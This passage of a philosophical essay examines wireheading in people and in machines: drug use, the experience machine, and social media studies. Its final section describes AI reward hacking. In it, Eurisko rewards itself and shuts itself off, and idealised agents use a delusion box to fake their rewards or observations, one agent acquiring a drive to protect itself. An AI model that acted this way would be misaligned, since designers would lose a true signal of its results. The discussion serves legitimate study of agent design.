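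If he seeks out or hires flatterers, he also wireheads himself. The brackets around "deliberately" make it unclear whether he has to know that he is doing so. Olds's rats are a borderline case. The experimenters implanted the electrodes, so the rats did not create the gap. But after its first shock, a rat would sniff in every corner of the box and handle whatever was in its way until it stepped on the pedal again. It was searching for more stimulation, though presumably not for a discrepancy between two kinds of utility. If the search has to be deliberate in that sense, the rat does not wirehead itself. A man clearly wireheads himself if he asks a surgeon for an electrode so that he can feel successful without doing anything.

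### Who counts as wireheaded

Heinisch's definition doesn't specify what true utility is, so it gives no verdict until someone chooses a standard. Here are the results for fitness, pleasure and informed desires:

| Is this person wireheaded? | Fitness | Pleasure | Informed desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A father with an electrode, who also loves his family** | Yes | Only if it brings craving more than pleasure | Yes, if he neglects them for it |
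| **A heroin addict** | Yes | Yes, once the pleasure has faded | Yes, if he would rather be free of the drug |
| **A diet soda drinker** | Doubtful | No | No, if a sweet taste is what he wants |
| **A couple using contraception** | Usually | No | No |
| **A user of pornography** | Yes, if it replaces sex that could lead to children | Only if it keeps him from something he would enjoy more | Only if it replaces a relationship he wants more |
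| **A person with a self-serving bias** | Perhaps not | Only if the mistake makes him miserable later | Yes, if he cares about really succeeding |
| **A person with an electrode, who wants only pleasure** | Yes | No, if it works as he hopes | No, if it works as he hopes |

By the standard of fitness, the couple would even be wireheading themselves, since they create the gap on purpose. The diet soda drinker is harder to classify than brazil84 supposed when he called nearly everyone a wirehead. Sweetness used to indicate energy, and the drink provides none, so the taste is misleading. But someone who already eats too much sugar may lose no fitness by drinking it, so a misleading cue doesn't always lower true utility.

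Heinisch suggested that self-serving bias might be a weak form of wireheading, along with confirmation bias and the excuses people make when their actions conflict with their beliefs. A driver, for example, may remember his neat parking and forget the dents, which helps him keep the pleasant belief that he is an excellent driver. A commenter called mfb thought that such distortions are strong enough to make people happier but weak enough to let them survive and reproduce more or less rationally. If so, natural selection may even have favoured them, and the driver has no gap by the standard of fitness, although he does have one if he wants to drive well.

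The heroin addict eventually fails by all three standards, though not always for the same reason. brazil84 said that heroin users value immediate pleasure and get it directly, so he couldn't see what they were missing. Another commenter, fubarobfusco, replied that some people take heroin to feel nothing, and others because not taking it has become unbearable. We wouldn't usually say that someone who takes aspirin for a headache is seeking pleasure. Such a heroin user may get the relief he wants while the drug keeps increasing his need for it.

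### Stan and the reluctant eater

Ghatanathoah's model case of wireheading is Stan, who has his family killed because he thinks happiness is all he wants. The kidnapper then brainwashes him into believing they are alive, which makes his model of the world false. But his first mistake was about himself, because he knew exactly what would happen to his family when he made the choice.

Stan's choice is systematic, even though he makes it only once, because it follows from a general policy. He would give the same answer to anyone who offered him a comforting illusion at his family's expense, for as long as he held his theory of what he wants.

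Ghatanathoah also described a less gruesome, opposite case. A man loves sweets but has decided that people eat only for nutrition, so he chokes down health food he hates. Suppose a plate of boiled kale gives him 9 units of nutrition and 1 of enjoyment, and a dinner he likes gives him 6 of each. If he really cares about nutrition and enjoyment equally, the kale is worth 10 to him and the dinner 12. He eats the kale because he counts only nutrition.

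The reluctant eater is wireheaded in Ghatanathoah's sense, because he has simplified his utility function and follows the simple version where it conflicts with the real one. The label is odd, since he gets less pleasure than he could, but his case shows that the fault in Stan's choice need not involve pleasure. Stan reduced all his goals to happiness, and the eater reduced his to nutrition. A miser who starves himself to save money makes the same sort of mistake if, on reflection, he would care more about his health than his savings.

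Under such a broad definition, a consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, could accuse people who refuse to lie of wireheading, as another comment on Heinisch's article pointed out. The consequentialist would say these people have mistaken a useful rule of thumb for the point of morality. They would reply that honesty matters to them in itself. The accusation then depends on which side is right about ethics, so calling the refusal wireheading adds nothing to the argument.

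### Direct rewards and fooled senses

Tim Tyler proposed a different classification in a 2011 essay, dividing what he called *utility counterfeiting* into two problems. In the *wirehead problem*, an agent gets its reward directly, as a rat does from an electrode. In the *pornography problem*, it manipulates what its senses receive, and the reward follows in the usual way. Nozick's experience machine falls under the pornography problem, as does the "delusion box" that computer scientists have imagined for artificial agents.

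Heinisch liked "utility counterfeiting" but suggested replacing "pornography problem" with "self-delusion". Tyler correctly objected that a delusion is a belief held firmly despite the evidence, and people can enjoy pornography without any such belief. Similarly, someone drinking diet soda can read the label and still enjoy the sweetness. Of the manager's two sources of error, the measure and the model, only the measure accounts for the drinker's gap.

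The distinction helps explain how a substitute works but does not cover every case. The couple using contraceptives have neither bypassed nor fooled their senses. The proud driver's senses are also accurate, but he remembers selectively.

Tyler and Ghatanathoah disagreed about whether pornography gives its users anything counterfeit. Ghatanathoah proposed testing this by whether people would drop pornography if they had a chance of real sex. He thought most would do so at once, which suggests that pornography is a less efficient way of getting something they value, not wireheading. Tyler replied that preferring real sex is compatible with his example. He had never claimed that users would turn down a partner, and he said he was describing the pornography problem, not the wirehead problem.

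Ghatanathoah's test can show that a substitute hasn't replaced the original goal, but not that the substitute does no harm. A shopkeeper who would gladly swap his forged banknotes for real ones still has forged banknotes. Someone who would accept a partner tomorrow might never look for one because pornography eases his loneliness. Tyler was asking how the stimulus produces its reward, while Ghatanathoah was asking whether the person is worse off. Tyler's description and Ghatanathoah's verdict are both correct for a widower who enjoys pornography and has no wish to remarry.

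### Forged money and exam cheating

Yampolskiy extends the idea to society. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter produces the measure without the goods. Exam marks are supposed to reflect what students have understood, but some students get them by bribing teachers, hacking into school computers or copying their neighbours' answers. He quotes a report that teachers also cheated once their pay depended on their students' results. He also lists companies that pay for favourable reviews, makers of fake brand-name goods, and people who have sex without reproducing.

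He thinks these people all go straight for a reward without the productive behaviour that is meant to earn it, and so fail to benefit society. But this shifts the question from the person's own utility to society's. A forger who wants a car and buys one with forged notes has a real car, though the seller may end up with worthless paper. On Heinisch's definition the forger is not wireheaded, because his own goals are satisfied in reality. He would be wireheaded if he wanted to be rich and was satisfied with printing notes that no shop would accept.

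Cheating on an exam is wireheading in Heinisch's sense only if the student exploits a gap between what the school measures and what she herself wants. A student who wants to learn French before moving to Paris is wireheading if she cheats, because the high mark will mislead her about how much she knows and she will be in trouble when she arrives. A student who needs a certificate to get a job may cheat and get the job. She is not wireheading, because the gap she exploits is between what the school measures and what the school wants.

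Contraception fits badly in Yampolskiy's list because it doesn't cheat anyone, including the couple. He does follow his emphasis on productive work consistently when he concludes that if machines could supply almost unlimited wealth, people who chose to spend their lives in artificial bliss would no longer be a burden and others would have less reason to object. He may be right about the burden, but that wealth would not help Stan, because his mistake was not economic.

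### Drugs as false signals

Drugs are the everyday case closest to the electrode. In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997), Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge explain why people are so vulnerable to them. Pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. Good feelings evolved to follow events that tended to help people's ancestors reproduce, such as a meal or a reconciliation, after the brain had processed information about them. A drug bypasses this processing and acts directly on the mechanisms that produce those feelings, falsely signaling a gain in fitness.

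Nesse and Berridge also consider drugs that block bad feelings. Anxiety and pain are useful defences, so blocking them can be dangerous, but Nesse and Berridge think it is often safe, for several reasons. A patient who takes a painkiller after an operation also blocks a signal, but he already knows about the wound and a doctor is looking after it.

Nesse and Berridge call the signal false because it wrongly indicates a gain in fitness. A woman who drinks coffee before work feels better without having succeeded at anything, so by that standard her brain has received false information. But she wanted to feel awake and she does, so it doesn't follow that she has been cheated of anything she wants.

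Their second point is a stronger objection to drugs from the user's own standpoint. They argue that the false signal takes over the mechanisms of both liking and wanting, so people may keep taking a drug that has stopped giving them pleasure. Such a user no longer gets even pleasure, the substitute that made the drug attractive. If pleasure was the user's true utility, wanting has become a substitute for it, and the drug increases wanting without increasing pleasure.

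### The contented pleasure-seeker

If the electrode works perfectly and its owner really wants only pleasure, he isn't wireheaded by Heinisch's definition, because there is no discrepancy to exploit. brazil84 thought this absurd, since in his view any reasonable definition of wireheading has to include a man who puts a wire in his brain to feel good and does feel good as a result. He later complained that Ghatanathoah apparently didn't count even moderate wireheading as wireheading.

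Ghatanathoah answered that they were only arguing about a word. He thought it was enough to agree that following a simplified version of one's goals is bad when it conflicts with the real ones, and that someone who spends all day getting pleasure from an electrode, doing only the minimum to stay alive, is almost always making that mistake. A clinically depressed person who used an electrode to improve her mood but otherwise lived normally would not be making it.

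brazil84 was right about ordinary usage. A word that comes from wires in heads ought to apply to a man with a wire in his head. But there is a similar difference between gambling and having a gambling problem. A man who bets on a horse once a year gambles, and whether he has a problem depends on what betting does to the rest of his life. "Wireheading" in the narrow sense refers to the method, and Heinisch's definition is better understood as an account of what goes wrong when the method does harm. It can then apply to people who have no electrode, and fail to apply to some who have one. The cost is that the same word has two meanings, and a writer who moves between them can make contraception sound like a rat pressing a lever.

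The contented pleasure-seeker may also be rarer than the objection assumes. The electrode could fail by his own standard, as it may have for the man with narcolepsy, who kept pressing a button that often left him frustrated. He could also be wrong about what his standard is. A commenter called Kindly said that somebody who decides to maximise his pleasure in life sounds more like a person who is mistaken about his utility function than like one who has found it. brazil84 asked whether people could, even in principle, test such a claim about themselves.

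## Can a feeling of discrepancy reveal wireheading?

Heinisch thought that people can notice they are wireheading without knowing exactly what their true or substitute utility function is. In her reply to the commenter who doubted that humans have utility functions, she wrote that "it suffices to have an icky feeling" that one is acting against one's true goals. Similarly, a woman whose watch shows nine when the sun is overhead knows the watch is wrong, even if she can't say what time it is.

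If this *felt discrepancy* is reliable, it helps answer brazil84's question about whether people can test claims about what they really want. A man who believes he wants only pleasure, but feels uneasy at the thought of living with an electrode, has some evidence that he wants something else too.

In her article, Heinisch attributes the feeling to people's intuitive understanding of when their substitutes break. In a later comment, she suggests that evolution gave people a list of things, or "schemas", that spoil their goals, and that these things simply feel icky. Her examples are the experience machine and electrical stimulation of the brain.

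A general sense of discrepancy would be a different mechanism from a set of evolved aversions to particular things. The general sense would respond to wireheading by any means, whereas the aversions would cover only the things they evolved for. Selection can't have produced a specific aversion to electrodes, because our ancestors never encountered any. The aversion would have to be to something broader, such as being drugged or losing touch with other people.

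### What the feeling has to respond to

The feeling is evidence of a gap between substitute and true utility only if it occurs more often when there is a gap than when there isn't:

*P(unease | gap) > P(unease | no gap)*

A person who feels uneasy about everything new will feel uneasy about some gaps, but also about a first train ride. Similarly, someone who feels uneasy about whatever the neighbours disapprove of will react to some gaps, but also to things that involve no gap. To find out what the feeling responds to, one would have to vary the size of the gap while keeping novelty and disapproval constant, and then vary novelty and disapproval while keeping the gap constant.

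Whether the feeling is accurate also depends on which standard defines the gap. The couple who use contraception fall far short by the standard of fitness but feel no unease, so if the feeling detects anything, it is probably failure by a person's own standards. Another couple might feel guilty because their church forbids contraception. Their guilt is accurate if they accept the teaching, because they are then acting against something they care about, but if they stopped believing it years ago, the guilt is only left over from a taboo.

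### Nozick's argument

Heinisch's main example of the feeling of discrepancy is people's aversion to the experience machine. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks whether you should plug in for life to a machine that can provide any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and believe that it was all really happening.

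Nozick thinks we would refuse, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine would confine us to a world that other people had made up. He concludes that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. In 1989 he added that few parents would wish their child a happy life that depended on deceptions, such as critics who only pretend to admire the child's work and a partner who is secretly unfaithful.

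He also advised readers who would plug in to check whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they overruled it because they believed that only experiences could matter. Stan made this mistake when he let the kidnapper kill his family. On Heinisch's view, the first impulse is the felt discrepancy, and Stan should have trusted it. But a first impulse to refuse can also come from fear of tanks and electrodes.

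Nozick was trying to prove that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that something isn't necessarily valuable just because most people want it, and instead treats Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation. Unlike Nozick, Heinisch needs to show only that people want contact with reality and feel uneasy because the machine doesn't provide it.

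### Already in the machine

If people refuse the machine because they want to live in reality, they should also want to leave it when they learn that they are already inside. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this on students in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students had to imagine a man telling them that their whole lives had been a computer program and asking whether they wanted to be unplugged. He tells some students nothing about their real lives, others that they are really in a maximum security prison, and others that they are really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

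Only 54 per cent of participants wanted to leave when they knew nothing about their real lives, and only 50 per cent wanted to leave for a life in Monaco. De Brigard attributed their reluctance to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He also mentions risk aversion in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025). However, each version had only 24 participants, so the difference between the two results is one student.

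Dan Weijers pointed out a further problem. De Brigard's story makes the machine the status quo, so the bias now favours the machine instead of reality. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), first-year marketing and philosophy students considered a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. The students had to say which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on his family and friends.

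Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and presented it to 81 people online. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with two pills, one that gives pleasant experiences but leaves the person living in the real world, and one that improves the person's overall functioning. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, returned to asking people what they would choose for their own lives, with 140 American participants. He asked another 101 to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered separate machines and would never be in contact with them again.

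| Study | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| **Weijers, 79 students** | Nozick's machine | 16% |
| **De Brigard, 24 students for each version** | Stay in the machine or return to an unknown life | 46% |
| | Stay or return to prison | 87% |
| | Stay or return to wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| **Weijers, 77 students** | Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
| **Rowland, 81 people** | Boris, equally happy in both | 10% |
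| **Hindriks and Douven** | A short version of Nozick's machine | 29% |
| | A pill for pleasant experiences | 53% |
| | A pill for better functioning | 89% |
| **Weijers, 140 people** | A machine for oneself | 42% |
| **Weijers, 101 people** | The same, after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% |

### How much is status quo bias?

*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, an earlier paper by Weijers, argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. His later figures suggest that the bias plays a smaller role. The share of students who would choose a machine for Boris is about 40 percentage points higher than the share who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past between the two lives. Only the last change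 directly tests status quo bias, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

Many students who refused Nozick's machine felt averse to it for reasons other than being cut off from reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might not work properly. Nozick's story also lets people out every two years to choose their next experiences, and 9 per cent of those who refused gave reasons such as how depressing that would be.

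Even so, 45 per cent of the students chose reality for Boris although it would make him much less happy. Those who chose the machine may also have valued reality but thought that so much extra pleasure was worth the loss, as Rowland argues. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly treats the answers as the results of trade-offs, not as direct intuitions about what is valuable.

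Rowland's own experiment removed the trade-off, and nine out of ten people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study seriously flawed because participants had no option to say that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality requires no sacrifice in this version. A woman who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters still has a reason to choose reality for Boris, in case she is wrong. So the result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

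### Losing reality or losing people

Ghatanathoah predicted in the discussion under Heinisch's article that many more people would enter the machine if their friends and relatives could join them there. Nozick thought that a shared machine might be less objectionable, but still objectionable. The 2018 survey tested something slightly different, because family and friends were in separate machines and participants had lost them whatever they chose. Acceptance rose from 42 to 68 per cent.

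This is bad news for the idea that people care about reality as such, but quite good news for Heinisch. Consider a man who refuses the machine because he loves his daughter. The machine would give him the experience of being with her, without her. His unease correctly picks out a gap between the substitute and what he wants. If she has already gone, staying outside won't bring her back, and his unease should weaken. That is roughly what happened. (Some participants may just have thought that a machine all their friends had chosen must be all right.)

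It also makes De Brigard's results harder to interpret. The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that unplugging means leaving everyone one has ever known, even if they were only part of a program. A student who stays in the machine for his friends isn't necessarily showing an irrational attachment to the status quo.

The results for the pills are similar. More people accepted the experience pill, which leaves their perceptions of the world intact, than accepted the machine. Almost everyone wanted the pill that would improve their functioning, so they can't have been averse to everything artificial. In the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024), Hindriks says the results fit Nozick's intuitions quite well. But pills are also more familiar than tanks, so the offers became less strange as the gap became smaller, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of strangeness and the gap.

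Practice in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that experts aren't immune to the biases that affect other people. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others ignored or embellished some part of the story. Some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Their aversion could reflect goals that they don't assume the stranger shares, or it could just be nervousness.

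People in all these experiments said what they would choose or recommend, which does not measure unease directly. They were also outside the machine. Anyone inside believes that the novel and the friends are real and has no reason to feel uneasy, so a feeling of discrepancy can at best warn people before they go in.

### Paying for limits

People can have second thoughts about using their phones while they are using them. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users, some of whom could set daily limits on their future use of particular apps. Nobody paid them to set limits, but having the option reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16 per cent over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up a few dollars to keep the option for three weeks. The economists estimated that self-control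 problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

Someone who sets a limit expects to want more of the app tomorrow than she now thinks she should have. This looks like a felt discrepancy that people take seriously enough to act on. It seems incomplete, though, because the study also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. The discrepancy also concerns how much she uses the app. A woman who limits herself to half an hour of Instagram may get what she wants from that half hour, so her limit doesn't show that Instagram is a counterfeit of friendship.

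In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students who used TikTok wanted an average of $59 to give it up for four weeks if other students kept using it. But they would have paid $28 for everybody, including themselves, to give it up. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Taking into account the apps' harm to people who don't use them, the economists calculated that 64 per cent of TikTok's users and 48 per cent of Instagram's would be better off if the app didn't exist.

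Even a widespread wish that TikTok didn't exist need not be a sign of mass wireheading. A student can have this wish and still be right to use TikTok as long as her friends do, just as people at a concert stand up because the row in front is standing. She may know exactly what she gets from it and what she loses by it. Her discontent is accurate, but it is about a situation she can't change alone, not a gap between her own substitute and true utility.

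Experiments that take an app away can show whether users were missing something. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants felt slightly better, and afterwards they used Facebook's mobile app about 23 per cent less than people who had not deactivated it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) covered about 35,000 people before the 2020 American election. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with those who gave it up for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04.

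An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Judged by pleasure, most users have little to gain from quitting. They could still be missing things that pleasure doesn't measure, like the book they meant to write. The fall in use after the break suggests that some had been opening Facebook more than they wanted to, though the break could also have weakened a habit without changing their opinion of the app.

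### Desires that feel alien

Addiction should be easy to recognize by a feeling of discrepancy. Because wanting can outlast liking, an addict may pursue a drug that no longer gives him much pleasure, and many addicts are painfully aware of this. Psychologists call a desire that feels alien to the person who has it *ego-dystonic*, the opposite of the ego-syntonic desires that Ghatanathoah recommended as a guide to true utility. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who washes her hands for the fortieth time, although she knows they are clean, has an ego-dystonic urge, and her sense of discrepancy is correct.

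Not every addict feels a discrepancy. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an unwilling addict, who wishes his craving did not control him, with a willing addict, who is glad to have it. The willing addict would feel no unease, and perhaps he has nothing to be uneasy about. But he may be content partly because the addiction has stopped him from thinking about the daughter he used to visit.

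Unease about a desire can also be misleading. Ghatanathoah pointed out that some desires feel alien only because people lack the time to satisfy them. A doctor who paints on Sundays may feel guilty because her patients are waiting. If she had more free time, she might paint without guilt, so her guilt shows that painting competes with her patients for her time, not that it is worthless.

The man who forces himself to eat kale is a harder case. Because he believes that people eat only for nutrition, he will probably feel that he is betraying his goals when he finally orders cake. But his mistake was eating the kale, and the feeling of discrepancy leads him away from what he really wants.

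The American Psychiatric Association listed "ego-dystonic homosexuality" as a disorder in its diagnostic manual in 1980 and removed it in 1987. Some gay men and women experienced their desires as alien, but they had grown up among people who told them that those desires were shameful. It would have been a mistake to treat their distress as evidence that the desires were not truly theirs, because the distress came from the taboo.

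### Would selection build such a detector?

Heinisch's idea that evolution protects people from spoiling their goals came up earlier in another LessWrong discussion. The commenter PlatypusNinja argued that people with a bug in their utility functions that made them want to wirehead would mostly have failed to reproduce, which would explain why most people are against it. Someone replied by asking why evolution would produce a fully general solution, when selection would simply have given people a distaste for any substance that harmed their ancestors.

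The evidence favours the reply. The gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations does not make heroin less attractive. People also become addicted to things that were rare or absent for most of human evolution, and they enjoy sugar without sensing that anything is wrong. A general detector should have worked better. It would also have had to compare pleasure with fitness, and no mechanism in the mind seems to represent fitness.

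The best defence of Heinisch is that people need no special detector. A man who wants his audience's respect will be upset if he believes that they are laughing at him, because he thinks he hasn't got what he wanted. Ordinary desires, ordinary beliefs and some imagination are enough to produce the feeling of discrepancy, even for machines that nobody has built. This defence gives up the evolved list, and it means that the feeling can be no more accurate than the beliefs behind it.

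The speaker who never suspects the laughter therefore feels fine, as does the manager who lunches with flatterers and thinks they mean it. Gradual change is just as hard to notice. Someone who adds one minute a week to the time he spends watching videos each evening will be watching 104 minutes more per evening after two years, though no week will have felt different from the one before. People can't feel a discrepancy they have no occasion to notice, but they can create an occasion by comparing this month with a diary from two years ago.

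People also feel uneasy about harmless things. Paul Rozin and colleagues showed in 1986 that people dislike juice after a dead cockroach has touched it, even when they know the cockroach is sterile. Feelings of this kind about electrodes would not be evidence about anyone's goals. A person can try to distinguish them from informative feelings by asking what exactly she would be missing. The man who refuses the machine can answer "my daughter", whereas the person who refuses the juice may only be able to say that it is disgusting. This helps, but people are good at making up reasons for what they already feel, and someone who can't put her reason into words may still have one.

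A more awkward worry is that the feeling of discrepancy is itself a product of selection. If pleasure is only a substitute, unease may be one too. A man might feel uneasy about spending his evenings on video games because they do nothing for his rank. His unease would then be a substitute for reproductive success, just as his enjoyment is, and would be no better a guide to whether he is wireheading.

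A feeling of discrepancy can be useful evidence about what a person wants even if it evolved, just as hunger is evidence that she needs food. She can check how reliable the feeling is by looking back at the things she gave up because they felt wrong and asking how often she was glad she gave them up. That check relies on other feelings and judgements, which also have an evolutionary history, but they don't all make the same mistakes.

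### How often the feeling would be right

Even a fairly good detector gives many false alarms if what it detects is uncommon. The following numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of a person's activities exploit a gap. She feels uneasy about 70 per cent of those, and about 20 per cent of the rest. Then

*P(gap | unease) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28*

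Out of 1,000 activities, 100 exploit a gap, and 70 of these make her uneasy. So do 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the activities that make her uneasy, then, 28 per cent exploit a gap, and if she gave up everything that felt wrong, she would lose 180 harmless activities to get rid of 70 bad ones.

The feeling is still useful, because it raises the probability that an activity exploits a gap from 10 to 28 per cent. Its absence is informative too, since only 30 of the 750 activities that don't bother her, or 4 per cent, exploit a gap. The result also depends heavily on which activities she considers. If she considers only those that already look suspicious, and half of them exploit a gap, then about 78 per cent of the ones that bother her do.

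She could also wait a month and think again. If her second reaction were independent of the first and equally reliable, she would feel uneasy both times about 49 of the 100 bad activities and 36 of the 900 others, so about 58 per cent of the activities that made her uneasy twice would be bad. But she would now miss more than half of the bad ones. In practice, the two reactions would not be independent. Thinking again does more to remove the effect of a passing mood than that of a lasting prejudice, because a taboo that bothers her in March will still bother her in April.

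Giving something up for a while provides another kind of evidence, because it lets her compare two ways of living that she has tried. The break has to outlast any withdrawal symptoms, or she will mistake the misery of the first few days for proof that she needed the drug. She should also pay attention to what she does instead, as well as to her mood. If she stops watching videos and starts seeing her friends again, that suggests the videos had replaced something she cared about, whereas if she only watches more television, they probably hadn't.

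Other people can notice what a person can't see in her own life, particularly slow changes and flattery. A sister who visits twice a year may notice at once that the person now talks about little except follower counts. But the sister has taboos of her own, and may object to a harmless pleasure because she doesn't share it. Her evidence is most useful when she reports what has changed and lets the person decide whether she minds.

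Nozick's first version of the experience machine allows for such a check. Every two years, its users leave the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose their next experiences. They could use that time to ask what has become of the people they used to know and whether they still want to go back in.

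## Detecting the gap in artificial agents

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Doug Lenat built a program called Eurisko that could rewrite its own rules to make interesting discoveries. He sometimes left it running overnight and found in the morning that it had shut itself off. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Lenat explains that Eurisko had changed its standards so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it shut itself off because a program that does nothing makes no errors. On another occasion, a rule appeared that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them. It got a very high rating because it seemed to have contributed to every success.

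Lenat wanted discoveries and wasn't getting them, so we can see what went wrong without a theory of well-being. Heinisch defined wireheading for machines as well as people, and a machine has a designer whose intentions can serve as the standard of true utility. Someone could have asked Lenat what he intended, but natural selection had no intentions for people that could serve as a similar standard.

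The designer's standard is still external to the machine. Yudkowsky thought that people wirehead when one part of them benefits at the expense of others, but a machine has no such division. Eurisko did well all night by the standards it had generated for itself, so the gap between those standards and Lenat's was a problem only for Lenat.

Designers sometimes create such a gap deliberately, as when Singh and colleagues penalised their simulated learners for thirst although only hunger affected fitness. A gap can also arise after designers have chosen the right goal, because the machine has to store that goal. Heinisch noted that a working program reads its utility function from one place in its memory and its record of past events from another. Changing either could raise its score.

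### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) imagines a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also writes a program for the box, which can replace each incoming observation with any other. At the start, the box leaves everything unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would use the box. All four are idealised reasoners that no real computer could run.

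A *reinforcement-learning* agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, as part of what it observes, and tries to collect as much as possible. Once it is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time. If *P* is its probability that there is a box, and *r* is the average reward it expects without using the box, it starts using the box at the latest when

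*P > 1 / (2 − r)*

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 would therefore use the box once it was more than two-thirds sure that it had one.

A *goal-seeking* agent gets one point when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose that reaching the goal in the world takes 10 steps, while the box can produce the right observations in 3. Real success is then worth 1/1,024 of a point and fake success 1/8, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks the box has only a 1 per cent chance of working.

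A *prediction-seeking* agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something predictable, so it no longer has to deal with the complicated world outside.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can. It learns most from observations it did not expect, and it can learn little about the rest of the world from a box it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it might use the box occasionally but will not do so consistently. Their argument is informal and strictly concerns an ideal version that already knows how its environment works, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

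The reinforcement-learning agent changes only its reward, so it can still see the world clearly, unlike many drug users. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their view of the world, which makes them more like a person in Nozick's tank. When Ring and Orseau let the environment alter an agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent had a reason to protect itself, because a damaged agent might stop programming the box. In a simplified case, its best behaviour was identical to that of an agent whose only aim was to survive.

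Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. This is an odd choice for a machine that is meant to do a job. A knowledge-seeking agent in charge of a hospital would care about its patients' recovery only insofar as it could learn something from it. The three agents that use the box all get their utility from what they observe, so they value the appearance of success as much as success itself. A designer could avoid this by not basing an agent's utility on its observations.

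### Why a machine might refuse

A designer could instead give the machine a goal about the world. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules produce moving patterns called gliders. Suppose a program must produce as many gliders as possible but can see only a small part of the grid. Yudkowsky doubted that any quantity calculated from only the visible cells would match the number of gliders in the whole grid. The program would need to build a model of the entire grid from what it sees, and have the goal of increasing the number of gliders in that model.

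*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems tend to develop certain drives unless their designers counteract them. Yampolskiy quotes Omohundro's argument that such systems will work hard to avoid becoming wireheads. Omohundro imagines a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win, and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. It could increase the count without winning. But if it represents winning correctly, it can predict that it will win fewer games if it spends its time increasing the counter. If it expects to win 1,000 games by continuing to play and none by setting the counter to a million, it keeps playing, because its utility is the number of games won and not the number in the counter.

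Whether an agent has reason to rewrite its own utility function depends on which version of the function it uses to evaluate the change. According to Tomasik (2014), an agent that scores an action by the utility function it will have afterwards can choose to rewrite that function so that everything gets the highest score, while an agent that uses its present function has no reason to do so. Tomasik thinks this also explains why people refuse the experience machine.

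Daniel Dewey extended the argument to sensors in 2011. If a machine tampers with its camera, its record of its actions will include the tampering, so a well-designed utility function will give little weight to what the camera shows. In Bill Hibbard's similar proposal, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and its utility depends on the state of that model. Deliberately altering an observation does not improve the modelled world, because the model also takes the alteration into account.

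In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this with his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He values his health and his wife, and he can foresee that the drug would make him stop valuing them. But many addicts could have said the same before they started. Robinson and Berridge's work suggests that the system that produces wanting does not always follow a person's predictions or considered goals. The argument for refusal applies only to a machine whose predictions and present goals determine what it does.

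### One error in a hundred

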